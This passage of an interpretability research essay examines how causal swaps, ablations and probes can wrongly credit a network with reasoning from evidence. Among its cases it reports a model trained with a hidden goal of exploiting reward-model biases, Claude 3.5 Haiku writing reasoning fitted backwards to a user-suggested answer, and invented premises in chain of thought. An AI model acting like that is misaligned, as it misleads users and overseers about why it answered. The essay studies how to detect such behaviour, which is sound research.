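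Training tends to find such directions because cross-entropy, the usual objective for DAS, keeps falling as the required answer becomes more probable, so it rewards a swap for making the network more confident than the source input did. The researchers tested this explanation by changing only the objective. At the last activation, patching the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire input. DAS trained with cross-entropy exceeded that effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, and its effect was typically 1.6 to 3 times as large, depending on the model. When they trained DAS from the same starting points to match the effect of replacing the input, its effect was typically within 3% of that target. This is convincing evidence that the objective produces most of the excess.

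Earlier in the network, they compared learned swaps with whole-state patching at 18,221 locations in six small models. The learned swap had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. The excess was usually modest, with a median of 14% of the effect of replacing the input, but in some places it was much larger. In one example, a film review whose writer says they cherished the film, whole-state patching at the word "cherished" in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B had 9% of the effect of replacing the whole review, while swapping the learned direction had 86%.

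Much of this excess came from attention. A swap can make later tokens attend to a word that would otherwise have received little attention. To measure this, the researchers froze all later attention at its values from the base run. Across the 18,221 locations, freezing removed 58% of the total excess but only about 10% of the total effect of whole-state patching. At "cherished", it removed 89% of the learned direction's effect.

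Accuracy scores can show the same problem. At 8,800 of the locations with an excess, IIA was also significantly higher for the learned swap (median 33%) than for whole-state patching (median 16%). But IIA cannot show an excess where whole-state patching already gets every pair right.

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose that anyone who reports a learned effect also measure the effect of patching the whole state at the same site, then divide the learned effect by this reference. A site sometimes has an effect only in combination with another, so they also patch it together with one other part of the sentence and count what it adds. They use whichever of the two arrangements is more effective on the training pairs as the reference. Any excess over the reference is due to the direction that training chose, and is not by itself stronger evidence about the site. If the reference is not clearly above zero,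 the learned effect is no evidence that the network uses the site at all. The last step is to freeze attention and measure how much of the learned effect remains.

This check would expose the false pass in the witness task. Suppose the base is an unreliable report, $(1, 0, 0)$, and the source is the same report from a reliable witness, $(1, 1, 0)$. Copying the whole layer leaves the answer at "no", because $f$ is 0 in both runs. The learned swap raises $f$ to 0.5 and produces a "yes". But the source is the only input this network gets wrong, so an experimenter who excludes all wrong answers will miss the discrepancy.

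The comparison works best when the base and source differ only in the evidence variable. If they also differ in footage, copying the whole state changes the footage too, so the effect of copying it is no longer the right reference for $J$. The size of an effect also doesn't settle whether a direction is genuine. In the copying network, swapping the disconnected and dormant pair makes the output exactly 5, the same as whole-state patching, so the ratio is 1. In GPT-2's residual stream, the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful had a larger effect than patching the whole state, 140.7% against 123.6%.

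### Activations that no input produces

Swaps can also leave the network in a state it never reaches by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) call this *divergence* in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Suppose the activations for one kind of input fill a disc of radius 1. The points $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are both on its edge, but copying the first coordinate of $(1, 0)$ into $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which lies outside the disc. They prove that some swap will land outside the region the activations fill unless that region is a box whose sides line up with the swapped coordinates. They also found divergence in all three of the common methods they tested, including the version of DAS that Wu, Geiger and colleagues had used on Alpaca.

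Some divergence is harmless because it doesn't affect the output. This happens when the swap moves the activations only in ways that have no effect on later layers, or when the output depends only on a value's sign and the swap doesn't change that sign. Whether divergence matters also depends on the claim. A change that has no effect on the next layer as a whole may still affect individual neurons' contributions, so it could undermine a claim about those neurons but not one about the layer.

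The harmful kind, which they call *pernicious*, works through parts of the network that are normally silent. In their example, a network has three neurons,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4),$$

and classifies an input as A if their sum is positive and otherwise as B. The activations for class A are $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 1, 0)$, and those for class B are $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1, 1)$. The third neuron is 0 on all four.

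To turn a B into an A, an experimenter might add the difference between the class averages, $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$. The first B input becomes $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$, and the network now classifies it as A. But the first two neurons are both 0, and the answer changes only because the third has become active. The experimenter would think she had found the difference between the classes, when she had used a neuron that never helps to distinguish them. If she moves the activations to the nearest point between the two natural A's, the effect disappears.

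A swap can also have side effects that don't show up in the test. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third class, C, and a signal from the context. After the intervention, the network outputs C once the signal exceeds 0.75, though normally it never outputs C when the signal is below 1. An experimenter who tested only weak signals would miss this. She can't test every context, but she can try several different ones.

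They suggest reducing divergence by adding a training penalty for the distance between swapped activations and natural ones with the same high-level variable values. On the Alpaca task, a small penalty brought the activations closer to natural ones without lowering IIA. In an artificial task, maps trained to stay close to natural activations also worked better on new classes. But they stress that a smaller divergence can still activate a hidden route, and they have no general method for telling harmful divergence from harmless. The penalty can also miss parasite features entirely, because their steering direction may be active in ordinary use, so a swap can put the network in a state that is normal for some other input.

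### Running the checks

It makes sense to begin with the checks that need no training, since a site that fails them may not be worth further work.

1. **Patch the whole state.** Use pairs that differ only in the evidence variable, and include inputs that the network gets wrong. Patch the site alone and together with one other part of the input. If neither has an effect, a learned swap at that site is no evidence that the network uses it.
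2. **Compare the learned swap.** Measure it against whole-state patching on pairs that played no part in training. If its effect is larger, retrain it to match the whole state's effect and see whether the hypothesis still passes.
3. **Freeze attention.** If the learned effect disappears and the effect of whole-state patching survives, the swap probably works by redirecting attention.
4. **Look for unnatural activations.** Compare the swapped activations with natural ones, list any neurons that become active only after a swap, and repeat the test in different contexts. Inside an MLP, also remove the disconnected part of the learned direction, rescale what is left to length one and swap again.
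5. **Draw the intervention landscape.** Inputs should already lie in the regions that produce their own answers. If the inputs separate along one direction and the outputs along another, suspect a parasite feature.
6. **Train a decoy.** Use the same kind of map to look for a variable that cannot be part of the reasoning. In Mansour's case, this could be whether the transcript mentions rain, with the map trained to make rain produce a guilty verdict. If the decoy scores as well as the fingerprints do, the original score counts for little.
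7. **Delete the learned directions.** Run the network normally without them, and compare the drop in accuracy with the drop from deleting random directions. A much larger drop suggests that the network needs something there. A small one is harder to interpret, because later layers may have made up for the loss.

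## Looking for deviant routes inside the network

A swap that passes all these checks probably changes the answer through connections that the network also uses in ordinary runs. Those connections can still carry evidence to the answer in the wrong way. The evidence may act only through an irrelevant feature, or the input may reach the answer by a shortcut that avoids the evidence variable. Another component may produce the same answer when the first one fails. Or the network may compute the answer first and then compute reasoning steps to fit it. Each would show up differently, so an experimenter has to look for them separately.

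### A stray intermediate

Suppose the witness network computes $J$ correctly from the report and the witness's reliability, but $J$ has no direct effect on the answer. Instead it raises a feature $G$ that also responds to an emphatic tone, and the network outputs "yes" whenever $G$ is high or there is footage:

$$W, R \longrightarrow J \longrightarrow G \longrightarrow Y \longleftarrow F, \qquad \text{emphatic wording} \longrightarrow G.$$

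The network reaches the answer that the evidence supports, but only through something that has no bearing on where the suspect was, as Miss Not does when the testimony upsets her.

If every transcript in the experiment has neutral wording, $G$ equals $J$ on every input. The network gets all eight inputs right, and all 64 swaps on $J$ match, because copying $J$ from the source also sets $G$ to the source's value. The high-level model has no variable for tone, so swaps on its variables cannot expose the problem.

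The experimenter can start by swapping $J$ while holding $G$ at its base value. The answer stops changing, so $J$ must affect it only through $G$. She can also set $G$ high in a case with no evidence, and the network will output "yes". But both results would be the same if $G$ represented a legitimate reason for the answer, such as "there is good evidence that he was there", so she also needs to find out what else raises $G$. When she rewrites the transcripts in alarming language, the network outputs "yes" for the three inputs that have neither good testimony nor footage. This test changes only the text, so the result can't be an artefact of the swap, as a parasite feature is.

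She has to suspect tone before she can test for it, and looking at which texts activate $G$ most helps. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) go further with *attribution graphs*, which trace how features inside a model influence one another and the output on a particular prompt. They build each graph from a more interpretable imitation of the model, then test it by suppressing features in the original model.

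One model they studied had a hidden goal of exploiting known biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's responses during training. Other researchers had deliberately trained it to do this. A feature representing these biases was active in all 100 short conversations the team tried, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the conversational format. When a user asked for top law schools, the model listed some and then changed the subject. In 42% of samples it mentioned calling 911, and in 56% it encouraged the user to vote. Suppressing the bias features cut these figures to 6% and 0%.

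So a feature irrelevant to the question can control part of a response. This case differs from the tone example because the conversational format, rather than any evidence, activated the feature, and nothing in the question supported the advice about 911. An irrelevant intermediate feature that led from good evidence to the right answer would be much harder to notice.

### A bypass

Let $T$ again record official language, which in the experimenter's data appears exactly when there is good testimony. Suppose the network computes $J$ properly and uses it, but $T$ also reaches the answer directly:

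$$W, R \longrightarrow J \longrightarrow Y \longleftarrow F, \qquad T \longrightarrow Y.$$

Any one of $J$, $T$ and $F$ is enough for a "yes". Copying $J = 1$ into a case with no evidence changes the answer to "yes", as it should. But copying $J = 0$ into a case with good testimony and no footage leaves the answer at "yes", because the official language is still there. Six of the 64 swaps fail, which gives an IIA of 91%. These are the only six that should have changed "yes" to "no". When adding evidence can change "no" to "yes" but removing it can't change "yes" to "no", the experimenter should suspect a bypass. To check, she can hold $J$ at 0 and run the network on transcripts with good testimony and no footage, where any "yes" must come from another route.

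On McCain's account, this network still bases its answer on the testimony, because $J$ would be enough without $T$, just as Sally's reasons would have been enough without her wishes. The case is worse if the answer depends only on $T$ and $F$ and $J$ has no effect, as may be true of the argument of Lehrer's lawyer. All 12 swaps that should change the answer then fail.

Real models can contain both a direct route and a reasoned one. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it answered "Austin". The graph showed a route from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin", along with direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin". When the team replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The two-step route therefore affects the answer, but the successful replacement does not rule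 out a shortcut. It also does not measure how much the shortcut normally contributes, because the team suppressed features by pushing them below zero, which may be stronger than an ordinary swap.

Training had rewarded the model with the hidden goal for putting chocolate in recipes, and when a user asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, it answered "Chocolate". The route through the bias features was weak, and stronger connections led to "chocolate" from features that are active for recipes in general. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables", so changing an answer through one route doesn't show that the other routes are minor.

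A bypass isn't always deviant. The direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin" may be memory, and someone who remembers a capital can have as good a basis for her answer as someone who works it out. A mixture of routes is harmless if each one depends on something relevant, as with the three mechanisms for finding an item in a list.

### Backups

In the bypass, both routes are active at once. A backup $K$ would contribute only when the usual route fails:

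$$W, R \longrightarrow J \longrightarrow Y, \qquad W, R \longrightarrow K \xrightarrow{\ \text{if } J \text{ is removed}\ } Y.$$

If the experimenter deletes $J$ and the answer survives, she may wrongly conclude that the network was not using $J$. Researchers call this kind of compensation *self-repair*, or the hydra effect, after a 2023 study of the language model Chinchilla. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) illustrates the problem with a component $x$ that normally equals the input $u$, and an output

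$$y = x + f(x, u).$$

In one version, $f$ is 0 when $x = u$ and $u$ otherwise. With an input of 5, the output is 5 whether or not we set $x$ to 0. In the other version, $f = -x$, so a later component cancels $x$'s contribution and the output is always 0. Setting $x$ to 0 leaves the output unchanged in both versions, even though $x$ produces the ordinary output only in the first.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) show how to expose a backup. They tested GPT-2 Small on sentences like one in which Kristi gives Juana a mango. Three attention heads are mainly responsible for outputting the right name, but deleting all three reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits. The direct contribution of eight other heads, which earlier research had identified as backups, rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

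The team prove that a fully dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component as long as the network is intact. They therefore measure how much damage the deletion of each component $u$ does before and after they delete the primary set $S$:

$$\text{growth}_u = \text{damage}(u \mid S \text{ deleted}) - \text{damage}(u \mid S \text{ intact}).$$

A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. Deleting the three primary heads while freezing the eight top-ranked heads at their normal outputs, so that these could not compensate, reduced the right name's lead by a further 0.90 logits. An experimenter can likewise delete $J$, freeze whatever grows in importance, and see whether the answer now changes. The method is less certain for other mechanisms. Across four mechanisms,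 including this one, the rankings correlated only weakly with direct measurements of repair (0.12 on average).

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that anything switches on. An earlier study, *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), had concluded that self-repair was noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation. Ahmad and his co-authors propose one. They asked four language models to judge statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. They then varied this signal gradually instead of deleting it. At a dose of $\lambda = 1$ it has its normal value, at 0 it no longer distinguishes true from false, and at −1 it has its value for the opposite statement. For a later component $r$, they measured the contribution to the right verdict at each dose and fitted

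$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

The contributions changed steadily as the signal shrank, and lines fitted to three doses predicted the contributions at doses between them fairly well. A backup that switches on should contribute nothing new until the signal is mostly gone, and then rise. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were *counterweights*, whose contribution grows as the original signal shrinks ($\gamma_r < 0$). On this view, the counterweight is already active in every ordinary run, and deleting the signal only increases its contribution.

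Seven of the ten testable heads in GPT-2's name task also followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Gong's figures fit this account quite well. The eight backup heads already contributed 0.57 before the deletion, and their response grew gradually as the team removed more of the primary heads, so "dormant" is probably the wrong word for them. But apart from these heads, the evidence comes from a single true-or-false task, and the straight line holds only up to a full reversal of the signal.

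Compensation in ordinary runs also seems common. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, layers partly reverse what the previous layer added, and that the reversal gets stronger as the previous layer's contribution gets stronger.

Neither a backup nor a counterweight is deviant in itself. A silent backup doesn't cause the ordinary answer, like the arsonist's device that failed while a short circuit burned the room. A counterweight does affect the answer, but the answer can still rest on the evidence, just as a juror can give some weight to the other side and still convict because of the fingerprints. Whether the compensating component is deviant depends on what it responds to. To test this, the experimenter should delete $J$, then change the report and the witness's reliability. If the answer still follows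 them, the component uses the same evidence. If it follows official language instead, the network could keep its answer after the evidence for it is gone.

### Reasoning fitted to an answer

Language models often write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This looks like evidence leading to a conclusion, but the order may be the reverse:

$$\text{suggested answer} \longrightarrow Y \longrightarrow \text{written steps}.$$

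Suppose a prompt adds that the police are sure of Mansour's guilt. The model might then call the fingerprint match strong *because* it is going to answer "guilty". An experimenter can test this by changing the suggestion and keeping the evidence the same. If the model then describes the match differently, the evidence alone did not produce the original description.

Lindsey and colleagues found this pattern in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave the model a problem that required the cosine of 23423, which it cannot work out directly, and told it that a person had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model divided 4 by 5 and gave the cosine as 0.8. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or division by 5 moved the response away from 0.8, and when the team suggested other answers, the model's written steps led to those instead. On a problem that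 required the square root of 0.64, the model calculated the right answer whatever the person had suggested.

This is good evidence about these two prompts, but the team chose them with a result in mind, and reports that its graphs give satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts it tries. The graphs also do not explain why the model attended to the suggestion. It is less clear that the final answer of 4 has a bad basis, because a person's report that they worked something out can be a reason to believe it, and dividing by 5 correctly gives what the cosine would have to be if they were right. The fault is that the model presents 0.8 as a step towards the answer, when 0.8 depends on that answer and so gives it no further support.

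Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found something similar on less artificial tasks in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*. They trained probes on five small language models to predict a yes-or-no answer from the activations just before the written reasoning began. On questions about anachronisms and social behaviour, the probes ranked a random "yes" case above a random "no" case at least 98% of the time. On logical deduction, where writing out the reasoning helped most, the probes did so between 69% and 88% of the time. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction often flipped the answer, and more often than pushing them in random directions did.

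The team's term for these answers, "pre-committed", is too strong, because a predictable answer can still be open to revision. When they replaced the written reasoning with misleading reasoning, every model changed more than half of its answers on anachronisms, the task where the early predictions were nearly perfect. They also kept steering the activations while the model wrote its final answer, so part of the effect may have come from biasing those last words. They had little success changing answers this way in a model trained specifically to reason.

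Probes applied partway through the reasoning need further caution, because what looks like an early decision may be preparation for the next word. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested probes just before a model mentions a wrong candidate answer. In Qwen3.5-4B, a probe identified the candidate about to appear 97% of the time, but a probe for the final answer was right only 22% of the time, close to chance. The result was reversed in Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on, but the task and the type of probe also differed, so the cause is unknown.

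Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, avoid this problem by measuring the probability of each possible answer after every reasoning step. The final answer's probability often jumps in a single step and then stays the same, and stopping after the jump shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with almost no loss of accuracy. So the later steps are not the reason for the answer, but the earlier ones may be. Difficulty also matters, since *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports early commitment on the fairly easy questions of the MMLU benchmark but not on the much harder GPQA-Diamond.

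An answer that agrees with a hint was not necessarily influenced by it. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) calls an answer *motivated* if the model would have answered differently without the hint, and *aligned* if it would have answered the same. An experimenter can usually tell the two apart by running the prompt again without the hint. She can also check that her method detects rationalization in a model trained to rationalize. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes how to train one on prompts that reveal the answer and ask for plausible reasoning to justify it.

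### Testing what the hypothesis leaves out

A stray intermediate, a bypass and a backup can all be in components that are not mapped to the high-level model. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* compares over thirty ways of scoring an explanation on ten simulated systems, ranging from a gas of particles to a 1970s computer chip. Each system has an explanation known to be correct and versions of it that the researchers deliberately broke. Only causal metrics that also intervened on unmapped components reliably distinguished the correct explanations from the broken ones.

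The paper's own metric is the *causal abstraction error* (CAE). The test chooses an intervention $\nu$ on the high-level model, such as setting $J$ to 1, and randomly picks a matching intervention $\mu$ on the network. On some runs it also overwrites the unmapped components with random values. It then runs both models, translates the network's result with the map $\tau$ and measures how far they disagree. The CAE is the average disagreement,

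$$\mathrm{CAE} = \mathbb{E}_{\nu,\mu,u}\Big[D\big(\mathcal{H}_{\nu}(u),\ \tau(\mathcal{L}_{\mu}(u))\big)\Big],$$

where $u$ represents the inputs and any random noise, and $D$ measures the difference between two results. A valid explanation should score close to zero. Unlike IIA, the CAE can compare intermediate variables as well as outputs, and can set values that no input would produce.

The researchers also built six small systems with subtle faults. IIA detected two of the faults and the CAE detected all six, but without the test of unmapped components the CAE missed two. In one that it missed, the hypothesis is that $x$ determines $m$ and $m$ determines $y$, but the system really computes

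$$y = m \vee (a \oplus b),$$

where $a \oplus b$ is 1 when exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is 1. Normally $a$ and $b$ agree, so this extra route stays silent. Swapping $m$ never disturbs it, but overwriting $a$ and $b$ at random does.

The CAE treats $G$ as unmapped in the network with the tone feature. If it overwrites $G$ with 0 or 1 at random, the network disagrees with the hypothesis in a quarter of those runs, because half have no footage and $G$ has the wrong value in half of these. But the score would be the same if $G$ were a harmless intermediate step that the experimenter had forgotten to include. The route through $a$ and $b$ also fails the test, although it never affects an ordinary answer. A high CAE therefore shows that the explanation is incomplete, but not that the network's reasoning is deviant. The experimenter has to add the missing component to the high-level model and find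 out what activates it.

The evidence for testing unmapped components is also limited, because only two of the ten systems have any such components. About 30 interventions were enough to expose most of the faults, but rarer faults require more. A shortcut that affects one transcript in a thousand would probably take thousands of interventions to expose.

### Errors and unfamiliar methods

Deviance is easy to confuse with ordinary error. A network that ignores reliability and computes $W \vee F$ will trust an unreliable witness and sometimes answer wrongly, but the report is still its reason for answering "yes". Like Turri's Mr Lacy, it uses a bad rule without any deviant causal chain. Researchers can also easily mistake a sound method for a deviant one because they didn't think of it. The rival algorithm $(W \vee F) \wedge (R \vee F)$ never computes $J$, so it fails the swaps, but it handles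 the evidence correctly.

The table compares these networks on the eight inputs, first with neutral wording and then with alarming wording. For the two networks that don't compute $J$, the swap copies $W$ or $W \vee F$ instead.

| What the network computes | Right answers, neutral wording | Swaps that match | Right answers, alarming wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| $J \vee F$, as hypothesised | 8 of 8 | 64 of 64 | 8 of 8 |
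| $W \vee F$, a mistaken rule | 7 of 8 | 56 of 64 | 7 of 8 |
| $(W \vee F) \wedge (R \vee F)$, an unfamiliar sound method | 8 of 8 | 44 of 64 | 8 of 8 |
| $G \vee F$, where $J$ or alarming wording raises $G$ | 8 of 8 | 64 of 64 | 5 of 8 |

The deviant network gets a perfect swap score, and the sound but unfamiliar network gets the lowest. Only the alarming wording shows which network depends on something irrelevant.

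Written reasoning needs a similar comparison, because you can't tell from a single transcript whether a false premise is an honest mistake or was invented to support the answer. Cox and colleagues pushed models towards the other answer, then sorted the reasoning behind the flipped answers by whether all its premises were true and whether the conclusion followed. In one example, a model stated a true premise and answered correctly, but after the push it wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. An invented premise changes with the answer the model is heading for, which a mistake that comes from ignorance should not do.

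Comparisons like these can only rule out the influences that someone has thought to vary. A network that relied on official language would pass a test that varied only the alarming wording, so each suspected shortcut needs its own transcripts.

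## From implementing an algorithm to answering for a reason

Suppose the witness network passes. All 64 swaps on $J$ succeed with a rotation as the alignment map, swaps on the other variables succeed too, and the checks for false passes and deviant routes find nothing. The network then reads a transcript in which a reliable witness places the suspect at the scene and there is no footage, and it outputs "yes". Someone who thinks that the testimony caused this answer in the right way could argue as follows:

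1. The network implements the high-level model, in which $J = W \wedge R$ and $Y = J \vee F$.
2. The activations aligned with $J$ represent what the testimony establishes.
3. The model's rule is a good one.
4. No fault inside a single step, too small for the model to show, makes that step deviant.
5. If a representation of the evidence leads to an answer by a good rule and without such a fault, the answer is based on the evidence.
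6. The network followed these steps on this transcript.
7. So the testimony caused this "yes" in the right way.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but the swaps mainly support the claim that the network implements the model. Even that claim needs more evidence than the interchange intervention Barez and colleagues describe. Theirs is a test of *sufficiency*, in which copying in the relevant information should make the behaviour appear. In the witness example, this covers only the six swaps that turn "no" into "yes". A network with a bypass through official language would pass all six, so the experimenter also needs the six swaps that turn "yes" into "no".

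### What the activations represent

Perhaps the activations only do what a representation of the testimony would do, without being about the testimony. Geiger and colleagues use three conditions for representation. The activations must carry information about something, the system must use that information for its task, and the activations must be able to *mis*represent that thing. Passing the test is good evidence that the first two conditions are met, since $J$ is 1 exactly when the testimony is good and the answer depends on it.

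Misrepresentation is harder to establish, partly because $J$ has the right value on all eight inputs in ordinary runs. Geiger and colleagues point out that an intervention can give a variable the wrong value, which makes the output wrong in a corresponding way. Copying $J = 1$ into a run with an unreliable witness does this. But Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, argue that such tests alone cannot distinguish a representation from a "mere causal mediator", which cannot be correct or incorrect. We also need to know what the state is *supposed* to track, and they suggest looking at the learning process that selected it.

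They illustrate the problem with a frog whose neural state is usually triggered by flies and occasionally by bees. If the state represents whatever triggers it, it represents flies-or-bees and is never mistaken. The network that sets $j$ from official language has the same problem. If official language and good testimony always occurred together in training, training favoured $j$ equally for tracking either. We could then say that $j$ represents good testimony and is sometimes wrong, or that it represents official language and is always right, and we could not determine which from the activations or the training history.

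Once we have decided what $J$ is supposed to represent, a network that occasionally makes mistakes can give us more evidence about $J$'s content than one that never does. Suppose the network wrongly outputs "yes" on a new transcript in which only the witness's mother vouches for his reliability. If $J$ is 1 there, and setting it to 0 corrects the answer, Millière and Buckner would count this as defeasible evidence of misrepresentation.

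However, Geiger and colleagues note that we can always avoid attributing a mistake to the network by choosing a different high-level model. If the network treats one unreliable witness as reliable, a model with that exception built in fits the network better, and relative to that model $J$ is never wrong. To call it a mistake, we have to prefer a simpler model that fits slightly worse. That may be reasonable, but the model with the exception would have a higher IIA.

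Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose a higher standard, for representations that resemble beliefs:

- *Accuracy*: the representation is mostly correct on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer.
- *Coherence*: it respects logic and does not change when someone rephrases a sentence.
- *Uniformity*: researchers can read it in the same way across different subjects.
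- *Use*: the model relies on it in deciding what to output.

Each can fail separately. In earlier work, the two philosophers tested probes that had judged the truth of simple sentences with over 80% accuracy. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%.

Use is also harder to show for beliefs than for grammar, because a belief can affect many different outputs. In one of their imagined cases, researchers push a model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, and the model then recommends taking a newspaper out in the rain. Similarly, if $J$ were a belief about the suspect, copying it should also affect the model's answer about whether his alibi holds, but the 64 swaps tested only one question.

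But the argument only needs $J$ to represent the evidence, not to be a belief. Accuracy and coherence seem essential for that, but uniformity doesn't. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, one that makes a representation useful to the people studying the model. A network could represent testimony differently in burglary and fraud cases and still base its answers on the testimony in both.

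### Faithfully following a bad rule

A network that ignores reliability and computes $W \vee F$ would pass every swap if the experimenter's hypothesis were $W \vee F$. A high score means the hypothesis describes the network well, but the rule it describes may still be bad.

Researchers can deliberately train a network to follow a bad rule. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when the prompt contained one set of names, such as Alice, and to use a faulty heuristic when it contained another set, such as Bob. A good enough interpretability test should find the faulty heuristic and give it a perfect score as a description of the model's computation.

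A defender can reply that this is an advantage, because the test shows what the rule is and we can then judge it ourselves. A bad rule also doesn't prevent basing, as Turri's example of Mr Lacy shows. So this objection matters only if "the right way" means a way that makes the answer justified, as it does for Wedgwood.

If it does mean that, somebody has to defend the rule. This is easy for the witness network but not for Mansour's trial, where it would mean saying how much a partial fingerprint should count. Herrmann and Levinstein avoid such judgements by testing for accuracy instead of reasonableness. They point out that it is hard to say which falsehoods a model should reasonably believe after reading most of the good text on the internet. Testing for accuracy is sensible for finding a model's beliefs, but it won't help here because Miss Not's verdict is accurate too.

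### Faults too small for the model to show

A high-level model leaves things out by design, and a fault could be among them.

Suppose the step from $J$ to the answer runs through two neurons that also respond to how emphatic the wording is. If $e$ measures emphasis from 0 to 3, they compute

$$a = \min(J + e,\ 3), \qquad b = \min(e,\ 3),$$

and the network uses $a - b$ where the high-level model uses $J$. When $e$ is 0, 1 or 2, the emphasis cancels out and $a - b = J$. When $e$ is 3, both neurons are at their maximum, so $a - b$ is 0 and the network ignores good testimony. An experimenter whose transcripts never go above 2 would see a perfect result.

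But this doesn't seem to undermine the network's answer to a calmly worded transcript. A juror who would stop listening if a witness shouted can still rely on what a calm witness tells her. The worrying faults are those that help produce the ordinary answer, such as Miss Not's upset or the lesion that makes Carlos conform to modus ponens.

We can divide the suspicious step into smaller ones and test again. This should eventually expose something like Miss Not's upset, because being upset depends on things other than the strength of the evidence, so some change of wording will produce the wrong answer. But it would not expose a lesion that did exactly what healthy reasoning does on every input, however finely we divided the steps, because the smallest steps are only sums and ReLUs, which look no more like reasons in a good network than in a bad one.

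A defender could say that if no input or intervention at the level of the reasoning would ever reveal a difference, the difference is in how the reasoning is built and not in the reasoning itself. Jewell would disagree, since he thinks Carlos doesn't believe for a reason. The defender seems to have the better case about trained networks. The contrast between a healthy part and a lesion is hard to apply when the same training process produced every weight, unless somebody has tampered with the weights afterwards.

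The experimenter can also make the causal model too coarse. If its only intermediate variable were "the evidence supports guilt", a network could pass the test no matter how it computed that variable. The model's steps need to be small enough for us to judge whether each one is a good inference.

### Taking the testimony to support the answer

The argument assumes that a good representation and a good rule are enough for basing. They are not enough on Paul Boghossian's well-known view, discussed by Millière and Buckner, that a thinker infers a conclusion only if she takes her premises to justify it (the *taking condition*). The witness model seems to have no variable for this.

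However, the reliability variable $R$ comes close to meeting Ye's version of the requirement. When there is no footage, $R$ controls whether the report has any effect, as Ye says a belief about support should. Regarding a witness as reliable is also close to thinking "if he says it happened, it happened", and Ye accepts a thought that simple. The swaps on $R$ are therefore some evidence that the network takes the report to support what the witness reports.

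Nothing similar controls the step from $J$ to "yes". Adding a variable for that step would start the regress that Ye stops at basic rules. The rule for this step is about as basic as a rule can be: answer "yes" to "was he there?" when good testimony establishes that he was.

This won't satisfy someone who thinks that taking must be an attitude of a person. Millière and Buckner note that, on this view, language models can't reason if they lack such attitudes. They also report the usual reply that such views make reasoning too intellectual and would exclude much unconscious reasoning and the reasoning of animals.

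Less demanding accounts are based on the kind of computation involved. Nicholas Shea distinguishes computations that depend on particular contents, like completing "Curiosity killed the" with "cat", from those that apply the same procedure whatever the content. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum also require language-like representations and a logical rule. Buckner's minimal account requires neither and allows inference by similarity.

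Swaps can test Shea's condition quite directly. The experimenter could copy $J$ from a burglary transcript into a question about whether a courier delivered a parcel. If the answer changes as the rule predicts, the same procedure probably handles both subjects. The evidence from real networks is mixed. Millière and Buckner cite a transformer that learned a general method for looking up variables in short programs, but also language models in which learned information about the world can override a general circuit for syllogisms. A model that passes the test on neutral subjects may therefore fail it when the evidence supports something the model has learned to treat as implausible.

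### Was this answer produced for the normal reason?

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is measured over many pairs of inputs, so a high score doesn't establish what a network based any one answer on, just as a juror who nearly always follows the evidence can still convict one defendant because of his face.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of making AI systems safe, has put at the centre of its research the question of whether a model produced a particular output for the normal reason. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a model that predicts what cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", or getting a model to report what it knows.) In a set of trusted examples, the diamond appears on camera because it is still there. In a new example, the model again predicts that the diamond will appear,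 but this may be because it predicts that a thief will leave a fake. Even if the fake were a perfect replica, the normal explanation would not apply, because the diamond staying in place would not be the reason the image stayed the same. This closely resembles a deviant causal chain, in which the right outcome comes about in the wrong way.

One of ARC's examples for language models closely resembles the witness task. A model outputs "yes" when someone asks whether at least one of two propositions is true. The output is the same whether the model gives it because of the first proposition or because of the second.

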